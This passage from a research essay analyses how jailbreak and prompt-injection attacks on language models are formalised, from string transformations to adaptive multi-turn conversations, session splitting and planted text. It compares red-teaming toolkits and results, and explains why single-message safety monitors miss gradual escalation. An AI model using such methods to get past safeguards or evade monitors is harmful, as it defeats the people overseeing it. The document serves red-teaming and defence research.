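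Fixing the environment also tends to give the attacker too much information. An attacker who knows the situation can choose a different text for each one, while an attacker who doesn't has to choose a single text for all of them. If S(w, u, e) is the chance that w succeeds, then

$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,e}\big[S(w,u,e)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{u,e}\big[\max_{w} S(w,u,e)\big]$$

Suppose half of all users ask an agent to summarize their day and half ask it to book a room, and that one planted text always works on the first request and another always works on the second, but neither works on both. An attacker who knows the request always succeeds, while one who has to write the text beforehand succeeds half the time. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what a single planted text can do, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

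In AgentDojo, a planted text that addressed nobody by name succeeded in 45.8% of cases on GPT-4o. Adding the user's correct name raised this to 46.1%, and a wrong name lowered it to 23.2%. On these figures, including a name helps an attacker only if they are at least 98.7% sure it is correct.

The planted text can also change during the run. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that contain a command to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. If the model's requests to that server reveal what it has found so far, the attacker can write the next instructions in response. The attacker is then following a policy, and no single string w describes what the agent will read, even when the user's request and the rest of the environment are fixed.

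## Languages that describe whole interactions

In the attacks that string languages cannot express, the software that sends the messages makes many of the important decisions, so a language for these attacks has to describe those decisions too.

### One addition at a time

The smallest addition is a list of messages in place of a single message, which is all that a fixed sequence needs.

A program could also store state between messages. If it can't read the target's replies, though, it is equivalent to a fixed list of messages, because it will send the same ones whatever the target answers. Someone could run it before the conversation, including any random draws, and save the messages it produces.

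Notes become useful once the program can read replies. Each message then comes from a rule

$$(q_t,\,m_t)=f(x,\,m_{t-1},\,r_{t-1})$$

where x is the request, q_t the message at turn t, m_t the notes after that turn and r_{t−1} the latest reply. Against the library chatbot that issues a four-digit code, the program only has to copy the latest reply. But suppose the chatbot gave two digits in its first reply and two in its second, then asked for all four. A program without notes would have to guess the first two, and would succeed one time in 100.

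A simpler way to use a reply is to branch on it. Suppose the program checks only whether the chatbot refused, then chooses between two prepared messages. A five-turn plan needs one first message, two possible second messages, four possible third messages and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. Each can be an ordinary string transformation of the request. Handling the four-digit code this way would take 10,000 branches, but a single instruction to copy the reply does the same job. Crescendo needs to copy replies because its messages refer to things the target has just written.

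Some attacks also retract a message after the target refuses it. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, a guide to the testing tool Promptfoo, notes that automating this saves testers from rebuilding conversations by hand. After a retraction, the target no longer reads the refused exchange, but the attacker may still remember it. A language that describes these attacks therefore has to keep the attacker's notes separate from the dialogue history.

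To describe a jailbreak that splits a song between two conversations, a program needs a history for each conversation and a step that joins the answers. To describe planted text, it also needs a model of the user's request and the environment.

### A general loop for conversations

In their August 2026 systematization, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues combine most of these additions, but not the environment, in one loop. Each turn has five steps:

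1. The attacker updates the strategy.
2. A query policy writes a message for each open conversation.
3. The target answers each message after reading that conversation's history.
4. The attacker updates a shared state, which carries information between conversations.
5. An extraction function produces a candidate output from all the conversations, and the judge scores it.

In symbols, with k numbering the conversations and ~ meaning "drawn at random from a distribution that depends on",

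$$\sigma_t\sim\mu(\sigma_{t-1},\mathcal{H}_{t-1},S_{t-1}),\qquad q_{k,t}\sim\pi(x,H_{k,t-1},\sigma_t,S_{t-1}),\qquad r_{k,t}\sim V(q_{k,t},H_{k,t-1})$$

$$S_t=\Phi(S_{t-1},\mathcal{H}_t),\qquad O_t=\Omega(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

Here σ is the strategy, μ the strategy update, π the query policy and V the target. H_k is the history of conversation k, and 𝓗 is the collection of all histories. S is the shared state, Φ the rule that updates it, Ω the extraction function and O the candidate output. In an attack with one conversation, S is empty and Ω usually returns the latest reply. For the song, Ω combines the two verses, so the judge reads the whole song.

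Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort multi-turn attacks by the part of the loop that organises them. Dialogue escalation depends mainly on the query policy, while strategy refinement depends mainly on the strategy update. Trajectory branching explores several histories and shares what it learns between them. Session splitting divides the task and relies on the extraction function to combine the answers. An attack can belong to several groups.

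The loop has no separate function for dividing a task. At the first turn, every conversation has the same request, strategy, shared state and history. For conversations to request different verses, the query policy needs an input that identifies the conversation, and the strategy or shared state has to record which verse each conversation requests. The loop also has no separate step for retraction, because the formulas only add to a history. A retraction has to be represented as a new branch that copies the earlier part of the conversation.

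The loop also assumes that the target's reply in one conversation doesn't depend on other conversations. Real services can break this assumption, as Anthropic did when it put extra filters on the h4rm3l researchers' whole account.

In this model, an attack succeeds if the judge's score reaches a threshold at any turn. Longer conversations therefore give the judge more chances to make a mistake, as repeated attempts do.

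### Interchangeable modules

*MT-JailBench* covers fewer attack types than the general loop, but it specifies more of the details that software needs to run an attack. It divides an attack into five modules. The strategy might be a persona or a series of topics, and the generation module turns it into messages. An evaluation function scores each reply. Flow control then decides whether to go on, retry the current turn, restart from an earlier one or stop, and a refinement module rewrites the message if the decision is to retry. One turn looks like this:

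$$q_t\sim G(\pi,x,H_{t-1},e_{<t};\gamma),\quad r_t=M(q_t\mid H_{t-1}),\quad e_t=E(r_t,x),\quad a_t=C(H_t,e_t)$$

In this formula, π is the strategy, G the generation module, E the evaluation function and C the flow control, which chooses the action a_t. The setting γ determines whether G generates its messages before the conversation (offline) or during it (online).

The framework groups the modules behind three programming interfaces: PromptGenerator, OutcomeEvaluator and FlowController. PromptGenerator writes and revises messages. The framework itself contacts the target and counts turns and retries, so researchers can give different attacks the same budget.

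The benchmark expresses five published attacks in this form. Apart from the timing of message writing, their settings are:

| Attack | Evaluation | Strategy | How it revises a message | What guides the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | five-point score | fixed | uses the reply | refusals |
| Chain of Attack | yes or no | fixed | uses the reply | similarity to the goal |
| ActorBreaker | five-point score | dynamic | uses the reply | refusals |
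| FITD | yes or no | fixed | inserts an intermediate step | refusals |
| X-Teaming | five-point score | dynamic | uses written criticism | scores |

Together with the choice of online or offline writing, these labels allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, of which the five attacks use only five. Researchers can therefore build new attacks by recombining parts of existing ones, as h4rm3l does with string primitives. The hybrid of Crescendo and X-Teaming is one such recombination.

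However, these labels are coarse. They distinguish Crescendo from ActorBreaker only by whether the strategy is fixed and when the attack writes its messages. They omit the instructions to each attack's auxiliary model, which contain much of what makes the attack distinctive, just as the name of a persuasion technique omits most of the wording, which the rewriter chooses.

The framework keeps one conversation history per attack. It can abandon a conversation and start again, but it has no module for running two conversations and combining their answers, so it can't express the split song. It also can't express the line hidden in Ana's calendar, because its attacker always writes directly to the target.

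### States, actions and rewards

Researchers who train attackers usually adopt a more general model, the Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices. The state is the current situation, an action is a choice, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Each action brings a numerical reward and leads to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

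Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, define the state as the request together with the whole conversation so far. The action is the attacker's next message. The target's reply completes the next state, and a judge's score between −1 and 1 is the reward. If ρ_t is the reward at turn t, the best policy is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\rho_t\Big]$$

Maximising this sum is not quite the same as maximising the ASR. A conversation with five partial answers scoring 0.4 each adds up to 2. A conversation with four harmless replies scoring 0 each, followed by a complete answer scoring 1, adds up to only 1. A strict judge would count only the second as a jailbreak.

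When the state contains the entire conversation, the Markov assumption holds almost by definition, as long as the target reads nothing else. But the same state hardly ever occurs twice. If the attacker and the target each chose from just 100 texts at every turn, there would be 10²⁰ possible five-turn conversations. Park and colleagues note that training methods that compare repeated visits to similar states are therefore hard to apply to open-ended dialogue.

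A shorter state would avoid this difficulty. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, published in October, replace the conversation with a brief summary that an auxiliary model updates after each turn. The attacker chooses the next message from the summary alone. This treats the summary as a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that helps to predict what will happen next. If c(h) is the summary of a history h, the assumption is that for every message q,

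$$P(\text{next summary, reward}\mid h,q)=P(\text{next summary, reward}\mid c(h),q)$$

Any two histories with the same summary must then be interchangeable.

The library chatbot shows how this can fail. Suppose the summary is "The chatbot has issued a code", without the digits. Conversations with the codes 4821 and 7350 would then have the same summary but need different next messages. Adding the digits would make the summary sufficient, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

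Novikova and colleagues call their assumption an approximation and note that the attacker never observes the full situation, because the target's disposition to refuse is hidden. In their tests, attackers that read the raw conversation did no better than those that used the summary. This suggests the summary left out little that their auxiliary models could use, though a more capable model might get more from the full text.

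Their model also separates what the attacker remembers from what the target reads. After a retraction, the refused exchange disappears from the dialogue but stays in the attacker's summary. Park and colleagues' state contains only the current conversation, so it cannot represent a retracted exchange.

A decision process can represent every type on the ladder of attacks if its state is large enough. The state could hold both conversations about the song, or Ana's request and her calendar, most of which the attacker can't see. But the definition doesn't specify what the state should include, so whoever builds the model has to decide. Like h4rm3l's generic Python primitive, a decision process covers nearly everything but by itself explains little about any particular attack.

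### Toolkits that separate wording from conversation

Security teams already use software that combines string transformations with programs for whole interactions. One example is Microsoft's *PyRIT*, an open-source toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems, which had reached version 1.2.1 by early December 2026. Its term for the component that runs an interaction is "attack". The original paper, *PyRIT* (2024), used "orchestrator", which also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 in July 2026 reorganised the toolkit around registries of attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers. The class names below come from June 2026 documentation, which predates that release.

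A converter transforms a prompt before the software sends it. Microsoft's *Converters* lists 82, of which 63 take text and return text. These 63 include Base64, Morse code, translation and persuasion, so they overlap heavily with h4rm3l's primitives. Others turn text into images, speech or documents.

Testers can chain converters, as in h4rm3l. Converters can also process replies, for instance by translating a French answer back into English.

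The attack is a separate component, and the tester gives it a chain of converters as a setting. Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* explains that the same converters work with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. If π chooses a message after reading the history h and c is the chain of converters, the target receives

$$q_t=c\big(\pi(x,h_{t-1})\big)$$

A tester could use π to ask the library chatbot for increasingly rhythmic prose, and c to write every message in alternating capitals. The tester could then switch c to Morse code without changing the code for π.

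The attack classes cover much of the ladder. PromptSendingAttack sends a single message. MultiPromptSendingAttack sends every message in a fixed list, even if an early reply achieves the goal. In RedTeamingAttack, an auxiliary model writes each message after receiving the previous reply and its score. ChunkedRequestAttack requests a text one piece at a time and scores the pieces together, but it does so within one conversation.

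Attacks can also contain other attacks. SequentialAttack runs several on the same goal and by default stops at the first success, so each attack is a fallback in case the previous one fails. h4rm3l's "then" instead passes the output of one step to the next.

PyRIT also lets testers begin with an invented dialogue. According to Microsoft's documentation of the attack classes, PyRIT labels invented assistant messages as simulated in its records so that readers can tell them from real replies. If the target doesn't accept a dialogue history, PyRIT merges the invented turns into the first message.

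Support for environments is more limited. In Microsoft's overview of the architecture, one target can be a storage account that another target later reads, so an attack can plant text there. Version 1.2.1 can also test a complete application, for example through a web browser. The application then supplies the tools and data, so the attack's description need not include them. Microsoft doesn't claim that its model is complete, and asks contributors to report any attack that doesn't fit.

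BargeInAttack sends audio to a voice system and can interrupt a reply partway through. In the general loop, *MT-JailBench* and the two decision processes, the attacker sends the next message only after the target finishes replying, so these formal models cannot represent the timing of an interruption.

Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes a toolkit with a looser design. A strategy receives a live session with the target, conducts a conversation, and returns it for the judge to score. The judge therefore receives any early success, unlike the judge of a h4rm3l program that contacts the target itself. However, the interface places almost no structure on how the strategy conducts the conversation.

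The table shows how the four main designs handle each type of attack.

| Attack type | General loop | *MT-JailBench* | Decision process | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformation | one conversation, one turn | limit of one turn | one action | PromptSendingAttack with converters |
| Randomised transformation | random query policy | random generation | random policy | converters that make random choices |
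| Fixed sequence | query policy that ignores replies | offline writing without retries | policy that ignores replies | MultiPromptSendingAttack |
| Policy | yes | online writing | yes | RedTeamingAttack |
| Split task | several conversations and an extraction function | no | if the state holds every conversation | joins answers from one conversation |
| Planted text | no | no | if the state holds the environment | can plant the text, but has no general model of the environment |

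### The price of greater expressiveness

Each addition makes the search for attacks harder. Suppose a string language has 30 primitives with fixed settings, which gives 30⁴ = 810,000 chains of four. If each message in a five-message plan can have its own chain, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ plans. The 31-message plan that branches on refusals allows about 10¹⁸³. A search can examine only a tiny fraction of these, even if an auxiliary model proposes sensible ones.

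Each trial also takes more computation. The h4rm3l search scored a program with five replies from the target, whereas five ten-turn conversations need 50. The target must also process the whole conversation again at every turn. If all messages and replies are equally long, it processes one text at the first turn, three at the second and five at the third, or n² texts over n turns. Ten turns therefore involve processing 100 texts, compared with 10 for ten separate messages, although services can save some of this work by storing text they have already processed. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* notes that adaptive attacks also need a second model to write the messages.

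Attacks that span a conversation are also hard to replay exactly. A tester can resend a stored prompt and know that the target has read the same text, but in a conversation the target writes part of that text anew each time. Even if it repeated each earlier reply word for word half the time, a five-turn conversation would reach its last message with the same history only once in 16 attempts. PyRIT saves conversations and scores in a database, so a tester can inspect an old run, but running the attack again may produce a different conversation. To make a result reproducible, researchers would have to report a success rate over many runs and the versions of the target, the auxiliary model and the judge.

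It is also hard to tell which message deserves credit for a success. Park and colleagues show that a training method that gives every message the conversation's total reward wrongly credits later messages with earlier rewards. For example, if the rewards in a three-turn conversation are 0.6, 0 and 0.2, the third message gets 0.8, including the 0.6 from the first turn. Counting only present and later rewards gives the three messages 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. This is more accurate, but the second message still gets 0.2 for the third reply, whether or not it contributed to that reply.

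Finding out how the second message in a conversation affects a jailbreak would require running the conversation many times with a different second message. A researcher can remove one step from a chain of string transformations without changing the rest of the program, but removing a message from a conversation can change every later reply and, if the attack is adaptive, every later message.

Finally, interaction programs are harder to read. A short h4rm3l chain shows the operations it will apply to any sentence. In an adaptive attack, behaviour depends on the instructions to the auxiliary model, the judge's threshold and the retry rules. A reader can't work out the second message without knowing the first reply. A transcript is easier to follow, but it shows only one possible path. PyRIT's printed results also omit abandoned conversations and the auxiliary model's dialogue unless the tester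 asks for them.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which the tester states a goal in ordinary English and an agent assembles and runs the attack. Anyone can read the stated goal, but it no longer determines which attack the agent will run.

### Keep the string layer or start afresh?

These drawbacks are a good reason to keep string transformations as a separate layer. Researchers can test a cipher on single prompts, then use the same code inside a conversation. They can change the wording while keeping the strategy fixed, or the reverse, and they can keep using existing libraries. The h4rm3l experiments suggest that short, meaningful names help an auxiliary model write programs. Such names are even more important in an interaction language because its programs are longer.

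The case for starting afresh is that wording often depends on the conversation. Suppose an attacker translates every message into French, and the next one is "Now put the third one in a limerick." "The third one" is *le troisième* if the third plant on the target's list was thyme, but *la troisième* if it was lavender. A converter that receives only the latest message can't determine which to use. Persuasive rewording has the same problem when the best argument refers to something the target has already conceded. Giving the converter the dialogue history would solve this, but the converter would then be a policy, and the layers would no longer be cleanly separated.

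Many operations in an interaction, such as retracting a message, interrupting a reply or opening a second conversation, aren't functions on text. A language built on strings has to add each of them as an extension. Garby and colleagues' language for agents is built on conversations and tool calls instead, which allowed them to prove general results about how information flows through its programs. An attack language designed this way could require every program to specify the user's request and the environment.

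The language should probably put transformations of form in one layer and transformations of meaning in another. Ciphers, encodings and alternating capitals don't require any knowledge of the conversation, so all 20 of Huang's transformations could remain simple string functions. Translation and persuasion, which h4rm3l and PyRIT both group with such transformations, would move to the layer that can read the dialogue history.

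## What tests built only from string transformations leave unmeasured

Suppose a library is choosing a chatbot and tries a thousand string programs on each candidate. A single success shows that a chatbot has a weakness, provided the judge is right that the chatbot did something it should have refused. If all thousand fail, the library has learned only that those programs don't work on that chatbot.

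An inequality makes the asymmetry exact. Write T for the programs in the test, P for all string programs and A for all attacks of any type. Because T is part of P and P is part of A,

$$\max_{a\in T}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in P}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

The test measures the left-hand side. A high value means the other two are at least as high, but a low value puts no upper limit on either.

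### What a clean result leaves open

A tester who draws strings at random can learn a little about the untried ones from failures. Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random combinations of known tricks yielded no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. If they drew evenly from the 100 million combinations that their building blocks allow, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.3% of those combinations are universal jailbreaks. That could still include up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also write a string that the building blocks can't produce.

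If string transformations fail against a model, a tester cannot infer that it resists other types of attack without separate evidence that the two kinds of robustness are correlated. In the extreme case of the library chatbot that asks for a code, every one-message attack fails, but an attacker who copies the code back always succeeds.

They don't always. Here are invented success rates for two chatbots:

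| Chatbot | Best string program | Adaptive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 48% |
| B | 18% | 36% |

The library would choose A after a string test and B after a test with conversations. An equally weighted average of the two tests would give both chatbots 27% and hide the difference.

Reversals like this are plausible. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones. The ratios in the table, 8 for A and 2 for B, are within that range. A single-turn test would still rank models correctly if they all had the same ratio, but it may not when the ratios vary this much.

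Conversation tests can't replace string tests either, because a test tries only some conversations, and a good string may beat all of them.

### Human red-teamers against single-message attacks

The best-known evidence of this gap is a Scale AI study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Li, Han and colleagues commissioned experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B. Three of them (RR, LAT and CYGNET) work on the model's internal activity, and the fourth, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply.

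For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people had 30 minutes each to jailbreak the model through an ordinary chat window. Reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the successes. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including PAIR. Each automated prompt had to work in a single turn. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
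|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The study's headline result is that human attackers had a success rate above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated attacks. This result holds for LAT and CYGNET, but human attackers reached only about 52% on RR, and DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks.

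The table also shows that CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but the red-teamers broke CYGNET more often. This comparison is rough because the automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper.

Li, Han and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. Ha and colleagues later flattened these conversations.

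The gap between human red-teamers and automated attacks doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The red-teamers could send several messages, but they also had experience, time and a choice of three settings for the model's randomness. Their successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The automated attacks ran with default settings, and more computing time might have improved them.

Separating these causes would take four tests, with people and software each attacking both in a single message and in conversation. The study tested only people in conversation and software with single messages. The researchers left out Crescendo, the obvious choice for an automated conversational attack, because its code was not yet available. They suggest limiting red-teamers to one turn in future work and warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison.

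On these requests, 91.6% of the successes took more than one turn. This shows how people work when they have a chat window, but not that they needed the extra turns. In the replay experiments with X-Teaming and TROJail, about half of an attack's messages were enough on average.

### Newer comparisons

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection in *MultiBreak*, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained small models to write conversations, tested the conversations on several targets, kept those that worked and retrained the small models on them. Every message is fixed in advance, so this is an open-loop test.

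With one attempt per conversation, the scripts succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini 74.8% of the time according to one judge and 80.4% according to another. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rates from the same two judges were 83.3% and 26.6%, which are too far apart to be reliable.

Song and colleagues compared multi-turn conversations with single-message attacks that ADV-LLM wrote for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

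The size of that gain is doubtful, for three reasons. Different writers produced the messages, so the comparison can't separate the writer's skill from the format. The benchmark also includes only conversations that had already worked on test models, while the single messages apparently were not selected this way. And the 44.8 points come from the five categories with the lowest single-message scores. Some of those scores were probably low by chance, so almost any second test would have improved on them. The direction of the result still agrees with Cisco's.

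Developers have begun to report single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. In its September 2026 system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in a single message slightly less well than the company's other recent models. Over several turns, its results were close to those of Mythos 5. A reader who had only the single-turn result would have concluded that the model was less safe in general. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also separates the two.

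OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", based on its offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. This comparison does not show how often jailbreaks in long conversations still succeed against GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment evaluations does not establish reliability across settings.

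### What a monitor can see

Services also run safety monitors, which check messages or replies while people use the model. A monitor that checks one message at a time has the same limitation as a single-message test. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe this limitation in terms of observation scope, meaning how much a monitor has access to at once, which can be one turn, one whole conversation, or several linked conversations.

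Suppose users send the library chatbot the message "Carry on in the same style" in 1,000 conversations. In 20 of them, the chatbot's last reply had slipped into rhyme, so carrying on would break its rule. A monitor that sees only the new message can't tell these 20 conversations from the other 980. It could block the message every time, but it would then interrupt 49 harmless conversations for every rhyme it prevented. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the message doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two groups. Reading the user's earlier messages might not help either, since the rhyme was in the chatbot's reply.

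Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that gradual escalation is usually visible only in the whole conversation. Some attacks are visible in a single turn because the attacker keeps the harmful request in each message and changes only the strategy. When an attacker divides a task among separate conversations, the whole task can be detected only by a monitor that can link them.

### Detectors in real conversations

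A wide scope makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* took GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, and applied it to dialogue. GradSafe attaches the word "Sure" to a prompt, as if the model had begun to comply. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to change the probability of that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares each new one with a stored average:

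$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla L(x,\text{“Sure”}),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here L is the model's loss on the reply "Sure", g is the average gradient for known harmful prompts, and the cosine is 1 when two directions are the same.

The researchers scored windows of one or more user messages and gave each conversation its highest window score. The attacks were the 537 human jailbreaks and 149 successful Crescendo conversations. The innocent conversations were 183 synthetic chats and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection. The researchers chose the WildChat conversations to match the human jailbreaks in length.

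The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Attacks | Innocent chats | Model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | synthetic | Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human | real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
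| Crescendo | real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human | real | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looks nearly perfect when tested against synthetic chats but is mediocre against real ones, and the AUC understates the false alarms. With three-message windows, a threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones, which is too many for a service to block. Some of these alarms may be justified, since some WildChat conversations do contain jailbreak attempts.

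On Llama, longer windows made detection worse. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen, the detector performed close to chance, and reading everything at once worked slightly better than reading one message.

The Crescendo result is the most relevant to observation scope. An AUC of 0.31 means that the detector usually rated successful attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. The detector read every user message but none of the model's replies. It missed the attack because the attacker's messages were polite and neutral, and the harmful content appeared in the replies.

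Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, had better results with a detector trained on whole conversations. In their two-level design, from the security company Zscaler, a small language model first turns each message or reply into a numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries across up to 24 turns, and can also use particular words from any of them. This takes less computation than comparing every word in the conversation with every other.

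They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. The safe conversations included "hard negatives", innocent dialogues that resemble attacks because they are long, change topic or become steadily more complex. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector caught and the share of safe conversations it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
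|---|---|---|
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same summaries, simply averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |

The two Llama rows suggest that extra turns alone did little to help a general-purpose model, although its instructions also differed between the two tests. The detector that averages the summaries did much worse than the one that compares them. Because both start from the same type of summary, this is better evidence that the relations between turns matter.

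The 2.8% false-alarm rate is an average over all the safe conversations, so the rate on long ones could be higher. Most of the safe test conversations also came from the same public collections as the training data, though Hu and colleagues removed duplicates. The GradSafe results show how much changing the safe conversations can matter.

Even a 2.8% false positive rate would make most alarms false where attacks are rare. Suppose a service has a million conversations and one in a thousand is a jailbreak. The detector would catch about 921 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 28,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm triggers a closer check by a larger model, but not if it ends the conversation.

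Neither study tested attackers who designed their messages to avoid the detector. The inference is therefore one-sided for monitors too, because a high detection rate on known conversations doesn't show how many new ones would get through.

### Reasons to keep string tests

String tests are still worth running. They are quick, because each request needs only one reply from the target. Human red-teaming takes much longer. Going by the average times that Li, Han and colleagues report, the successful attempts in their main experiment alone took about 170 hours.

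String tests are also repeatable, which makes it easier to compare two models. In an adaptive conversation, each model receives different messages, so a difference in success rates may come partly from the attacker.

Many conversations also contain string transformations. Red-teamers labelled each jailbreak in the human dataset with its main tactic, and they labelled 156 of the 537 "obfuscation", which covers burying harmful content among harmless symbols, synonyms or data. In one published example, the first message is ordinary and the second is written in characters that resemble normal letters. A library of string programs can test much of this wording, but without the conversation around it.

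Flattening recovers some of the rest, but it missed most of the successful Jigsaw attacks on GPT-4o. Scripted conversations such as those in *MultiBreak* are a compromise in which the attacker's messages stay the same from one model to the next, even though the models' replies differ.

A developer could sensibly run string tests first and fix any failures before running slower tests. A clean result on the string tests is a reason to go on to the others.

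### What a balanced test suite would report

A fuller test would use the same harmful requests for each type of direct attack, so that differences in success rates don't come from some requests being easier than others. It would need separate tasks for agents.

| Test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Single messages | success rate of the best program, and how many programs the tester tried |
| Scripted conversations, each with a flattened copy | both success rates, and how often only one version worked |
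| Adaptive conversations | success rate at several limits on turns and retries |
| Planted text | harmful actions, listed by environment |
| Monitor | attacks caught, false alarms on real conversations of similar length, and observation scope |

The flattened copies would show how much of a conversation's success depends on its form. In a smaller round of testing, human red-teamers could look for attacks that the software misses. Limiting some of them to a single message would also supply one of the two comparisons missing from the 2024 study.

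Each success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, even for the exact attack tested. The tests should be run both with and without the monitor, because an attack can succeed equally often against a vulnerable model with a good monitor and a robust model without one.

The suite should not combine the rates into one score. Of the two invented chatbots, A scores better if string tests count for more than half of the total, and B if they count for less. The right weights depend on the product. The library should choose A for a form that accepts one question and keeps no history, because that form exposes the model mainly to single messages. It should choose B for a reading adviser that talks with people for half an hour.
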